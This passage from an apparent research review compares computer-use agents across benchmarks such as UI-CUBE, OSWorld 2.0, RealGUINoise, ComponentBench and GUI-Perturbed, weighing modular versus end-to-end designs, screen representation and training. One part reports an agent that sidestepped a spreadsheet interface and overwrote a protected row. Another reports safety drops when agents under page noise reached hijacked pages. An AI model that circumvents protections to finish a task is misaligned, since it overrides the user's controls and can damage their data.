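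The paper tested three agents it calls end-to-end: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's computer-using agent and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, though this report classes Claude as a general model in a thin loop. The two modular agents were Cradle, which has six modules including memory and self-reflection, and Agent S2, which pairs a planner with grounding specialists. Every agent had 1,000 steps per game.

All the agents did badly. The most successful agents finished two of the 34 games, both hidden-object games from the same series. Cradle, with UGround as its grounder, finished none. It reached 4.56% of the milestones with GPT-4o as its backbone and 6.59% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People finished 51% of the games within 1,000 steps and 97% without a limit, so the limit was tight, but they still reached 79% of the milestones within it.

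The agents failed in three main ways. They planned poorly, returning to the same places and repeating actions even when they had the clue they needed. They misread unusual layouts. They also lacked what the paper calls lateral thinking. In an escape room, for example, an agent might keep circling the locked door and miss the clues nearby.

A small experiment with hints helps separate planning failures from perception failures. In a Sherlock Holmes game, Claude reached one milestone in 1,000 turns on its own. With a list of subtasks, it reached every milestone in 758 turns, so it could evidently operate the game once it knew what to do. In an escape game that depended on recognising complex patterns, the hints didn't get it past the first milestone.

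These scores are weak evidence about design because the agents ran on different models. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude inside Cradle, with the same grounder, added two points to the milestone score. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is probably far smaller than Claude, so size alone could explain a gap between them. GPT-4o may also have had an unfair advantage, since its answers to three of ten questions about the games showed prior knowledge or invented details, though it did not play better as a result. The paper's own framework provides a more informative comparison that keeps the model the same.

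### A memory for clues

The COAST framework gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet three roles. A seeker explores the game and writes down possible clues. A mapper matches the clues with things the agent saw earlier and turns the matches into subtasks, such as using the newspaper in the bird cage. A solver then attempts the subtasks, and the cycle repeats until the agent reaches its step limit.

Claude finished two more games with COAST than without it, and its milestone score rose by up to 2.78 percentage points. Finishing one more game from scratch would add 2.94 points, so the overall gain is small.

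In a test on five games, adding the mapper to the seeker and solver raised the share of milestones reached from 57.9% to 65.6%, which suggests that the mapper matters. But most of the increase came from one detective game, where the score rose from 37.5% to 62.5%. COAST also didn't improve perception, because the same Claude model was still reading the screen, and a clue that the model didn't recognise couldn't be stored in memory.

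COAST counts as modular here because its developers divided the work into fixed stages with separate prompts. Cradle also has a memory, but it finished no games with the same Claude model and UGround. A module's benefit seems to depend on whether it suits the problem. COAST's developers designed it for games in which old clues matter, and it didn't consistently beat Claude alone in visual novels, where they matter less.

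### From single controls to business workflows

Office software can be unfamiliar in a different way, because the controls are ordinary but the procedure is new. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Park and colleagues, 2025) contains 136 simple tasks and 90 complex ones. The simple tasks involve one control or a short interaction, and include twenty kinds of date picker. The complex tasks include copying data between sources and completing workflows in imitations of SAP, Workday and other business systems. All the researchers work at UiPath, which sells automation software, and one of the agents they tested is UiPath's own.

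That agent, UiPath Screen Agent, combines a general model as planner with a grounder based on UI-TARS-7B, and adds modules that review its work. Averaged over three screen resolutions, the agents each completed 67% to 85% of the simple tasks but only 9% to 19% of the complex ones. Cristescu and colleagues call this drop a "capability cliff". They attribute it to fundamental limits in the agents' memory, planning and coordination, and don't expect better training or prompting to fix those limits.

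Longer tasks should also produce a steep fall in success rates. The simple tasks took people 5.6 steps on average and the complex ones 41.4, about 7.4 times as many. If errors are independent and an agent never recovers from one, a success rate of s on simple tasks implies a rate of about s^7.4 on complex ones. The table applies this formula to the results at 1920 × 1080. The figures for people are overall averages.

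| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks | Complex tasks, expected from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 73.5% | 11.9% | 10% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 84.6% | 16.4% | 29% |
| UiPath with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.4% | 13.4% | 24% |
| UiPath with GPT-5 mini | 89.0% | 26.9% | 42% |
| UiPath with GPT-5 | 91.2% | 28.4% | 51% |
| People | 97.9% | 61.2% | 85% |

Task length alone accounts for Claude's fall and for much of everyone else's. The other agents did worse than the formula predicts, but so did people, who had never used the programs before. Cristescu and colleagues mention long instructions, answers that people had to format by hand as structured data, and strict checks that rejected a whole run for one mistake. The complex tasks were therefore harder per step for both people and most of the agents, so a limit specific to current agents is only one possible explanation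 for the rest of the fall.

The comparison between designs is also inconclusive. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as its planner, UiPath's agent did about as well as the two single models. With GPT-5 as its planner and the same framework and grounder, it completed twice as many complex tasks. The study didn't test GPT-5 or Gemini alone, so it's unclear how much the framework added to either. The scores on complex tasks are all multiples of 1/67, so they probably cover only 67 of the 90 tasks, in which case the gain from Gemini to GPT-5 was only ten tasks.

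The planner also affected how well the agent coped with a larger screen. When the resolution rose from 1920 × 1080 to 4K, UiPath's modular agent lost 53% of its successes on simple tasks with Gemini as the planner but only 24% with GPT-5, using the same grounder. GPT-5 may have described the targets more clearly, or it may have been better at detecting missed clicks and retrying. Claude and OpenAI's agent lost 49% and 58%, about as much as UiPath's agent with Gemini, its weakest planner.

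### Succeeding at the same task twice

An agent may fail an unfamiliar task because it lacks the skill, or it may have the skill and fail by chance. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) measured how much chance matters by repeating OSWorld tasks. Earlier results had shown that Agent S3 with GPT-5 completes many more tasks at least once in ten attempts than it completes in all ten.

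The researchers measure reliability with a score called Pass^k, which estimates how often k runs of a task would all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the score for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. An agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs has an average success rate of 80%, but its Pass^3 is only 56/120, or 47%.

Most of the variation between runs occurs on certain tasks. GPT-5 in Agent S3 succeeded in 57.6% of runs on average. If every task had that chance of success, the agent would pass all three runs on 19% of the tasks, but it passed all three on 45.4%. The study reports the same figures for six agents, and the last column shows how much of the average success rate remains when all three runs must succeed.

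| | Design | Average success | Success in all three runs | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA | End-to-end | 22.6% | 12.5% | 55% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | End-to-end | 25.3% | 15.2% | 60% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | In Agent S3's setup | 32.9% | 22.2% | 67% |
| Kimi K2.5 | General model | 50.8% | 35.7% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | In Agent S3's setup | 57.6% | 45.4% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General model | 70.2% | 61.2% | 87% |

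The more capable agents were also more consistent, without exception. The end-to-end agents were the least capable and the least consistent, so their inconsistency may be due to their lower capability rather than their design.

Randomness in the model's output explains only part of the variation. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made three of the agents always choose the most likely output. This helped the two end-to-end agents, and UI-TARS passed all three runs on 20.5% of the tasks, up from 15.2%. But Qwen3-VL-8B became less reliable, dropping from 22.2% to 16.6%. Even without random choices, UI-TARS had an average success rate of 29.0%, so it still passed some tasks in only one or two of the three runs. These remaining differences presumably came from the computer or the websites, such as a page loading more slowly in one run.

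Cosmetic changes to the desktop also made Claude less reliable. The researchers kept one of three ordinary runs and replaced the other two with runs that had a different cursor size, dock position, icon theme and time zone. One of the two also had a different wallpaper. The share of tasks that Claude completed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, a statistically significant drop. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi's hardly changed. The researchers didn't run this test on either end-to-end agent.

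### How the wording of a task changes the result

Clearer instructions affected GPT-5 more than the cosmetic changes did. One OSWorld task reads "Make Times New Roman the default Font", and the agent changed the default for the open document, but the scoring script checked the default for all future documents. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions to include whatever the script checked, then corrected 25 of the 361 by hand because the new wording made the task impossible or gave away the answer. With the rewritten instructions, GPT-5 in Agent S3 passed all three runs on 57.6% of the tasks, up from 45.4%. Claude improved from 61.2% to 67.3% and Kimi from 35.7% to 38.2%.

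Some of this gain comes from fixing errors in the benchmark. In one task, the user asks for five addresses of self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the script accepts only a list of three. An agent that follows the original request correctly will always fail, and one that passes after the rewrite is no more capable than before. The font task is more like an ordinary misunderstanding, which a person might resolve by asking.

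Feedback from a simulated user after a failure helped more than clarification in advance. The feedback described what was wrong without listing the steps, and the agent could retry up to five times. With this feedback, Kimi passed all three runs on 63.4% of the tasks, compared with 49.6% when it was told only that it had failed. The simulated user had access to the scoring information, so these figures are an upper estimate of what a real user's feedback would achieve.

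Keeping to a plan based only on the instruction and the first screenshot had inconsistent effects on an agent's stability. Plans drawn from earlier runs, which listed what had worked and what to avoid, were more useful for some models. After two rounds, GPT-5 passed all three runs on 65.1% of the clarified tasks, up from 57.6%, and Kimi on 42.4%, up from 38.2%. Claude dropped in the first round and partly recovered in the second, ending at 66.2%, down from 67.3%, possibly because it often solves tasks with code, whose effects may not appear in the screenshots used to make the plans.

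Such a plan is closer to the memory in a modular agent than to anything in end-to-end training. But making one requires earlier attempts at the same task, and in this study the planning model also received information on which attempts had succeeded. The plan could therefore help an agent file an expense report in an unfamiliar program only after the agent had already attempted one there.

### Long tasks in 2026

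*OSWorld 2.0* includes software that few earlier benchmarks cover, such as the engineering program FreeCAD and the music editor MuseScore. Completion rates fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, while none of the models shown completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Short tasks could be hard too, and 44% of those that take people less than half an hour were hard for agents. In one, a pop-up kept moving, so its close button was no longer where the agent clicked.

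GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and programming interfaces, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those and the screen. In a purchasing task, Opus left the spreadsheet's structure intact but missed an approval in a chat message. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. An agent that uses code to avoid an unfamiliar interface can thus break a rule that the interface would have shown. Every model devoted less than 7% of its effort to recovering from and repairing mistakes.

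Newer models score much higher. In early September, Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 72.6%, compared with 54.8% for the best model in the June paper. These are partial scores, which give credit for unfinished tasks.

The paper tested models without elaborate frameworks, so it does not compare performance with and without them. But a small change to the harness can matter. When Opus 4.7 could request several actions at once, it completed 18.2% of the tasks instead of 13.9%, or about five more tasks. Opus 4.8 completed about two more.

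Results for frameworks come from other sources. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reports 73% for Simular's Sai and 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cross calls Sai's figure a success rate, but Yutori lists almost the same number for GPT-5.6 Sol as a partial score, so both of Cross's figures are probably partial scores. Sai would then be about level with GPT-6 Astra and behind Claude Fable 5.1. Steel.dev warns that its list for this benchmark mixes runs by the benchmark's developers with runs by vendors, and the same caution applies to this comparison.

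*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a framework built around Qwen 3.7-Plus, which completed 2.8% of the tasks in the original paper. Even comparing the framework's result with that figure wouldn't isolate the framework's effect, because *LongHorizon-Harness* also adds a channel for shell commands and uses Qwen 3.7-Plus to play the simulated user, a role that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had in the original runs.

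### Comparisons with the same model

Neither modular nor end-to-end agents have been shown to do better on new tasks. The best evidence for modules is the COAST framework, which helped Claude finish two more games. But in the Scratch study, where agents had to drag blocks together in an unusual interface, the Agent S2 framework lowered the scores of two of the three models. Both experiments added a framework to a general model, so they don't test end-to-end training.

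The evidence for end-to-end training is no stronger. Apart from OpenAI's agent, the end-to-end agents in these studies were small, and their low scores could be due to their size. OpenAI's agent did about as well in UI-CUBE as UiPath's modular agent with Gemini, but the two used different models. Showing that the training helped would require comparing OpenAI's agent with a modular agent built on the same model before that training.

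It is also hard to tell whether a task is new to an agent. *FlashAdventure* checked for prior knowledge with a few questions about its games, but UI-CUBE's imitations of SAP and Workday resemble products with many public tutorials and screenshots. A model that does well on them may be good at learning new software, or it may have been trained on material about the real programs.

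## Whether architecture, screen representation or training decides robustness

Suppose an update replaces the calendar's "New Event" button with an icon that has no entry in the accessibility tree. An agent that finds buttons through the tree will miss it, whether the agent consists of one model or six modules, though an agent that works from screenshots may still find it. If the update adds a dark theme instead, the screenshot agent is more at risk, as UI-TARS was in *OpenApps*.

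Cases like these suggest a third view, that robustness depends less on the number of modules than on how an agent represents the screen, including how it specifies what to click, and on how developers trained its models. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly attributes robustness to a combination of representation, grounding, control loop and memory rather than to any single architectural feature. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang and colleagues put more weight on training.

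Architecture and representation are hard to separate, because some modules exist only to produce a representation. OmniParser, for example, turns a screenshot into a list of numbered elements. A fair test would vary one factor and keep the others fixed. The available studies do this to different degrees.

### Seven agents and 42 kinds of noise

Wu and colleagues ran seven agents on 207 everyday tasks, 172 on copies of websites such as Amazon and YouTube and 35 in Android apps. Each task had a clean version and a noisy one. The 42 kinds of noise fall into four categories:

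- Visual noise changes what is on the screen, for example with a cookie banner or pale text.
- Temporal noise delays or interrupts the agent, for example with an incoming call.
- Behavioural noise makes controls respond in unexpected ways.
- Logical noise adds misleading or contradictory content.

Six of the agents used GPT-5.5, and Claude Computer Use ran on Claude Opus 4.8. A task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts reached the goal within ten steps. In the table, a dash marks a score that the paper gives only in a chart. The last column covers only visual noise.

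| | What it receives | How it picks a target | Clean | Noisy | Relative drop | Drop, visual noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshot | Coordinates | – | – | 13.8–42.9% | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshot | Coordinates | 85.6% | 71.4% | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Mobile-Agent-E (phone) | Screenshot, OCR, detected icons | Coordinates | 40.0% | 25.7% | 35.8% | 12.5% |
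| Browser-Use | Screenshot, page structure | Listed element | – | – | 13.8–42.9% | 41.4% |
| WebVoyager | Annotated screenshot, element text | Listed element | 31.3% | 17.9% | 42.9% | 20.0% |
| AppAgent (phone) | Labelled screenshot, elements from XML | Listed element | 40.0% | 8.6% | 78.6% | 62.5% |
| OpenManus | Text from its tools | Tool call | – | – | 13.8% | 6.2% |

The ranges for Claude Computer Use and Browser-Use are the lowest and highest drops among the web agents. AppAgent uses Android's structured XML description of the screen.

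None of the seven agents is end-to-end, so the study can't compare end-to-end agents with pipelines. It does show that performance depends heavily on the system around the model. With the same model, GPT-5.5, Self-Operating Computer completed 85.6% of its clean tasks and WebVoyager 31.3%. Self-Operating Computer has the simpler design, in which the model receives a screenshot and returns one action at a time.

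Under visual noise, the three agents that click coordinates lost 6.6% to 12.5% of their successes, while the three that choose from a list of elements lost 20.0% to 62.5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that clicking coordinates may avoid errors in identifying elements, but they call the pattern exploratory because the agents differ in many other ways. With six agents, a separation this complete between the two groups would occur by chance one time in ten.

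The phone results come from very few tasks. Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent each completed 14 of the 35 clean tasks. Of the noisy tasks, Mobile-Agent-E completed nine and AppAgent three. If noise affected both equally, a gap of at least six tasks would occur by chance about one time in nine. The drops under visual noise, 12.5% and 62.5%, equal one eighth and five eighths, so the agents probably lost one and five tasks out of eight.

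The phone comparison also can't separate the effect of screen representation from that of architecture. Mobile-Agent-E clicks coordinates, but it is also modular, with separate roles for planning, acting, reflecting and taking notes. Those roles could also explain its smaller drop.

### How three attempts affect the comparison

Counting the best of three attempts makes strong agents look more robust than they are. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in three is

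1 − (1 − p)³.

If every task were equally difficult and attempts were independent, Self-Operating Computer's scores would imply that noise reduced its success rate per attempt from about 48% to 34%, a relative drop of 28% rather than the reported 16.6%. WebVoyager's rate would have dropped from about 12% to 6%, a relative drop of 46%, close to the reported 42.9%. These figures are rough because real tasks vary in difficulty, but the true gap between the two agents' relative drops is probably smaller than the table suggests.

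The two agents may also have faced different tasks. Neither 85.6% nor 31.3% corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 172, and Wu and colleagues ran each agent only on the tasks compatible with it.

People completed the sampled tasks within the ten-step limit, but an agent that takes a wrong turn may run out of steps while recovering. In one run, an agent that had to search a shop for a white dress clicked a deceptive banner, landed on the wrong page, searched the page's source code and returned to the search box, but reached the limit before it could report a result. Some frameworks also allow several actions in one step, so the same limit lets some agents do more than others.

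### Recovery and safety

Wu and colleagues measure such detours by counting the steps that must be added, removed or changed to turn the clean run into the noisy one, then dividing by the length of the clean run. Self-Operating Computer had the highest value, 1.34, and also the highest success rate under noise. AppAgent had the lowest value, 0.79, and the lowest success rate, possibly because it gave up early. A low value is therefore not reliable evidence of robustness.

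Even when both runs succeeded, the average was 0.81. But two clean runs of the same task would also differ somewhat, and without a figure for that difference we can't tell how much of the 0.81 comes from noise.

For much of the noise, an agent's ability to recover may matter more than how it represents the screen. Visual noise caused the smallest average drop, 16.0%, compared with 23.1% for behavioural, 26.7% for logical and 35.3% for temporal noise. When a page loads late, the agent has to recognise that its last action hasn't taken effect yet, and it can't work out how long to wait from coordinates or a list of elements.

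An agent can also keep completing tasks while becoming less safe. Claude Computer Use lost few successes under visual noise, but across all noise its safety score fell from 98.6% to 78.6%, the largest drop among the web agents. The score is the share of runs without an unsafe action or consequence, such as ending up on a page that reads "You are hijacked!". Self-Operating Computer also works from screenshots and had a smaller drop, so screen representation can't fully explain Claude's result. On the phone tasks, safety fell from 100% to 80.0% for Mobile-Agent-E and to 54.3% for AppAgent.

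### One harness, three representations

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) isolated screen representation much better. It has 2,910 short web tasks, each centred on one kind of control, such as a date picker or a slider. People needed a median of two steps per task. In one task, a page shows three similar tables, and the agent has to filter only the invoice table and press that table's "Apply" button.

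Six general models attempted the tasks in the same harness with three screen representations: a screenshot with the accessibility tree, a screenshot with numbered boxes, and a plain screenshot on which they had to click coordinates.

| | Accessibility tree | Numbered boxes | Plain screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% |
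| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 74.7% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 73.5% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 54.4% | 50.5% |

Each of these agents is a single model in a thin loop, so the number of modules is constant within each row. Changing only the screen representation changed GPT-5 mini's score by 34.2 percentage points, so module count can't be the only thing that matters. The experiment didn't vary module count, so it doesn't show that module count is irrelevant.

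The screen representation also affects how risky it is to replace a model. Switching from GPT-5.4 to the smaller GPT-5 mini would raise the score by 1.6 points with the accessibility tree but lower it by 34.9 points with plain screenshots, a relative drop of 42%. The tree supplies the positions of the controls, so a model with weaker vision can still use them.

More structure doesn't always help. GPT-5.4 did better with plain screenshots than with either aid, and adding numbered boxes lowered its score by 6.8 points. Guan and colleagues suggest that the boxes add clutter for models that already find targets well.

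The best representation also depends on the type of control. Averaged over the six models, agents completed 72.1% of drag-and-drop tasks with the tree, 57.4% with plain screenshots and 31.8% with numbered boxes. On sliders and other controls that need a precise value, agents scored between 53.8% and 56.2% with all three representations. They usually found the right slider but couldn't move it by the right amount, and a better list of elements doesn't solve that problem.

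Guan and colleagues also tested one end-to-end agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which completed 12.6% of the tasks from screenshots. It ran in its own harness and is probably much smaller than most of the other models, so its low score is weak evidence about end-to-end training.

### Clutter and covered buttons

Scores with plain screenshots were 14.3 points lower on pages with a medium amount of clutter than on pages with none, while scores with the accessibility tree were only 0.2 points lower. The tasks on cluttered pages were different and might have been harder for other reasons, but agents attempted the same tasks with both representations.

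For GPT-5.4, clutter even reversed the ranking. On clean pages, it scored 86.1% with plain screenshots and 81.6% with the tree. With medium clutter, it scored 72.6% with plain screenshots and 82.3% with the tree. A developer who chose plain screenshots after testing on clean pages would therefore get worse results on cluttered ones than with the tree.

These results seem to contradict *RealGUINoise*, where agents that clicked coordinates lost less under visual noise. Browser-Use, a framework tested in both papers, lost 0.8 points to medium clutter in *ComponentBench* but 41.4% of its successes to visual noise in *RealGUINoise*.

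The most likely explanation is that the two studies disturbed the page in different ways. The clutter in *ComponentBench* surrounds the target with other content, but Guan and colleagues prohibited invisible elements and overlapping click traps, so a list of elements remains accurate. The visual noise in *RealGUINoise* includes banners, videos and embedded pages that cover the content, and a transparent layer that intercepts clicks.

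If a cookie banner covers the "New Event" button, the page's structure may still list the button as available. An agent that relies on this list could try to click the button and hit the banner instead. An agent that uses screenshots can see the banner and close it first. Either method can fail if a transparent layer covers the button, because the layer is invisible in a screenshot and the list may not show which element is on top.

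Wu and colleagues similarly argue that a structured representation helps only while it matches the visible screen. Their results by type of noise fit this explanation. The worst drops, up to 100%, came from types that included an embedded page, while blurring the page or washing out its colours had almost no effect. But they don't break these figures down by agent, so we can't check whether covered buttons caused most of Browser-Use's losses. The studies also used different models and step limits.

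### Changes that people can't see

Agents that read a page's structure can fail more often when the page's code changes, even if it looks much the same. *Affora* (Gao, 2026) built sixty interactive components in plain HTML and in eight libraries of ready-made controls, keeping the tasks and content the same. Agents completed 91% of the tasks in plain HTML but between 68.3% and 86.7% in the libraries, a relative drop of up to 25%.

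Many failures involved choices that appeared in the page's structure only after a click, or controls whose current state was hard to read from that structure. In one set of repairs, giving controls correct roles and names raised success from 43% to 67%, and also exposing the available choices and current state raised it to 90%. If a calendar's developers switched to another library, users might see no difference, but an agent could lose access to the list of available times.

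Gao also tested the opposite change by restyling components without altering their structure. Agents that read the structure still completed 99.5% of the tasks. Agents that received screenshots completed 92%, compared with 94% for unstyled controls. These screenshots had the possible targets marked, so the result doesn't apply to agents that must find a button unaided. The tasks were also easy enough that most scores were close to the maximum.

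An agent that reads a page's structure can be robust to new styling but fragile when developers rebuild the page with other components. An agent that also receives a screenshot can compare the two, but having both isn't enough to make it robust. Browser-Use had both in *RealGUINoise*, and its performance still dropped sharply.

### Three models with the same architecture

In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang and colleagues instead compared three 7-billion-parameter models that differ in training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general vision-language model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B is that model trained further for GUI use, and GTA1-7B is UI-TARS-1.5-7B trained further with reinforcement learning to locate targets. All three have the same architecture and work from screenshots, so differences in their performance should come mainly from training.

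The test covers only grounding, in which a model receives one screenshot and one instruction and has to click the right element. Wang and colleagues prepared 390 such examples from saved web pages and rendered each in four ways: unchanged, restyled with the buttons in a different order, at 70% browser zoom, and with smaller text. Each instruction identifies the target either by name, such as the "Submit" button, or by position, such as "the button above 'Email'".

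| | Named target, normal | Named target, 70% zoom | Position given, normal | Position given, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |

Zooming out lowered every score, and the drop was statistically significant in nine of twelve tests. UI-TARS fell from 91.0% to 84.9%. In tasks that require ten clicks and allow no recovery from errors, that drop would cut the share completed from about 39% to 19%.

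Restyling changed 14.9% of individual click results, almost as many as zooming, which changed 15.5%. Restyling made 378 correct clicks wrong and 320 wrong clicks right, so average accuracy barely changed. Zooming made 485 wrong and 241 right, so accuracy fell more. Even when average accuracy is stable, an agent can fail at a task that a user relied on it to do. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

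Wang and colleagues conclude that the models memorise where elements appear at a fixed scale. In some errors, a model clicked where the target had been before zooming. Restyling also changed the order of buttons, which should hurt a model that relies on memorised positions, but it caused a significant drop in only one of twelve tests. Zooming out to 70% also shrinks a button to about half its area, making it harder to see and hit. Memorised positions may explain some of the errors, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of smaller targets.

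### Spatial wording

Describing a target by its position lowered scores much more than any visual change did. UI-TARS-1.5 fell from 91.0% to 35.0%, ten points below the general model it was built on. Training for GUI use had apparently made it better at finding named elements but worse at handling spatial relations. GTA1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, scored 65.8%.

In planner and grounder pairs, the grounder depends on how the planner describes a target. The same grounder may succeed with one planner and fail with another that is equally capable, because one names the button and the other writes "the button above 'Email'". Planners can't always avoid spatial wording, since some icons have no label and some pages contain several identical buttons.

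Written reasoning narrowed UI-TARS's accuracy gap between named targets and spatial descriptions from 63.3 points to 48.7. It lowered GTA1's accuracy in every condition. GTA1's developers had trained it with reinforcement learning to output only coordinates, and Wang and colleagues don't know whether that format or reinforcement learning itself caused the drop.

### Light training on varied screens

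If narrow training causes these weaknesses, training on more varied screens should reduce them. Wang and colleagues tried this by training UI-TARS-1.5 on restyled pages, zoomed pages and pages with smaller text. They used LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones, here equal to 0.042% of the model.

The training did not work. Averaged over both kinds of instruction, accuracy on unchanged pages was 63.3% before training, 63.1% after training on 6,500 examples, and 61.4% after three passes through about 25,000 examples. Zooming still lowered the model's accuracy by between five and six points, even though its training had included zoomed pages.

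Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that more data worsens the damage. But one pass through the 25,000 examples left accuracy at 62.9%, so repetition seems to have done more harm than the number of examples. The smaller changes could be due to chance. It is clearer that none of the versions became more robust.

The result applies to a very light form of training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might succeed, and some have. Ishmam and Marino improved their models by training on several website designs, Park and colleagues by training on several users' phones, and Sun and colleagues by training on disturbed screens.

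### Supervised or reinforcement training

Wang and colleagues suggest that the method of training matters as much as the data. In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce recorded answers, and the loss is

loss = −log p(recorded coordinates).

Suppose the recorded click is at x = 640, the centre of a button 100 pixels wide. A guess of 638 would press the button and a guess of 940 would miss it, but neither is the recorded answer, and the loss doesn't depend on which would have worked. GTA1's reinforcement learning rewards only the guess of 638, so the model also learns from its own mistakes, such as clicks on a neighbouring button.

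The results with spatial wording fit this account, since accuracy fell after GUI training and rose well above its original level after reinforcement learning. However, the developers of UI-TARS-1.5 haven't published its training recipe. Wang and colleagues infer from the earlier UI-TARS that the model relied on supervised training and preference optimization, but its training may have included reinforcement learning too. GTA1 was also trained on additional data, and each model had its own prompt and output format.

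GTA1's developers trained UI-TARS-1.5 with reinforcement learning on five datasets. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on 25,000 real examples from those datasets, using supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. The supervised version's average accuracy fell slightly, to 62.9%, while GTA1's was 79.3%, so the data alone didn't produce GTA1's improvement. But LoRA changes so little of a model that the comparison doesn't show whether full supervised training would also have failed.

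Ishmam and Marino's model learned by imitating recorded runs, so its successful training on several website designs counts against a general rule that supervised methods fail. It chose actions from the accessibility tree, whereas UI-TARS had to predict coordinates. Supervised training may be adequate for learning which element to press but less suited to learning exactly where that element is.

Higher accuracy after reinforcement learning also didn't mean greater robustness to zoom. GTA1 found more targets at every zoom level than the general model, which had no GUI training, but with named targets both lost 4% of their correct clicks. UI-TARS-1.5 lost 7%. With spatial wording, GTA1 lost 12%, the general model 11% and UI-TARS-1.5 15%.

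Training in disturbed environments targets robustness more directly. Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained agents on OSWorld tasks with live disturbances, so they had to practise waiting, dismissing interruptions and recovering. The agents succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 30.3% of the ordinary tasks and 29.0% of the disturbed ones, a relative drop of 4%. But an agent can fail seven times because of a pop-up and still count as successful, so the drop could be much larger for a user who runs it once.
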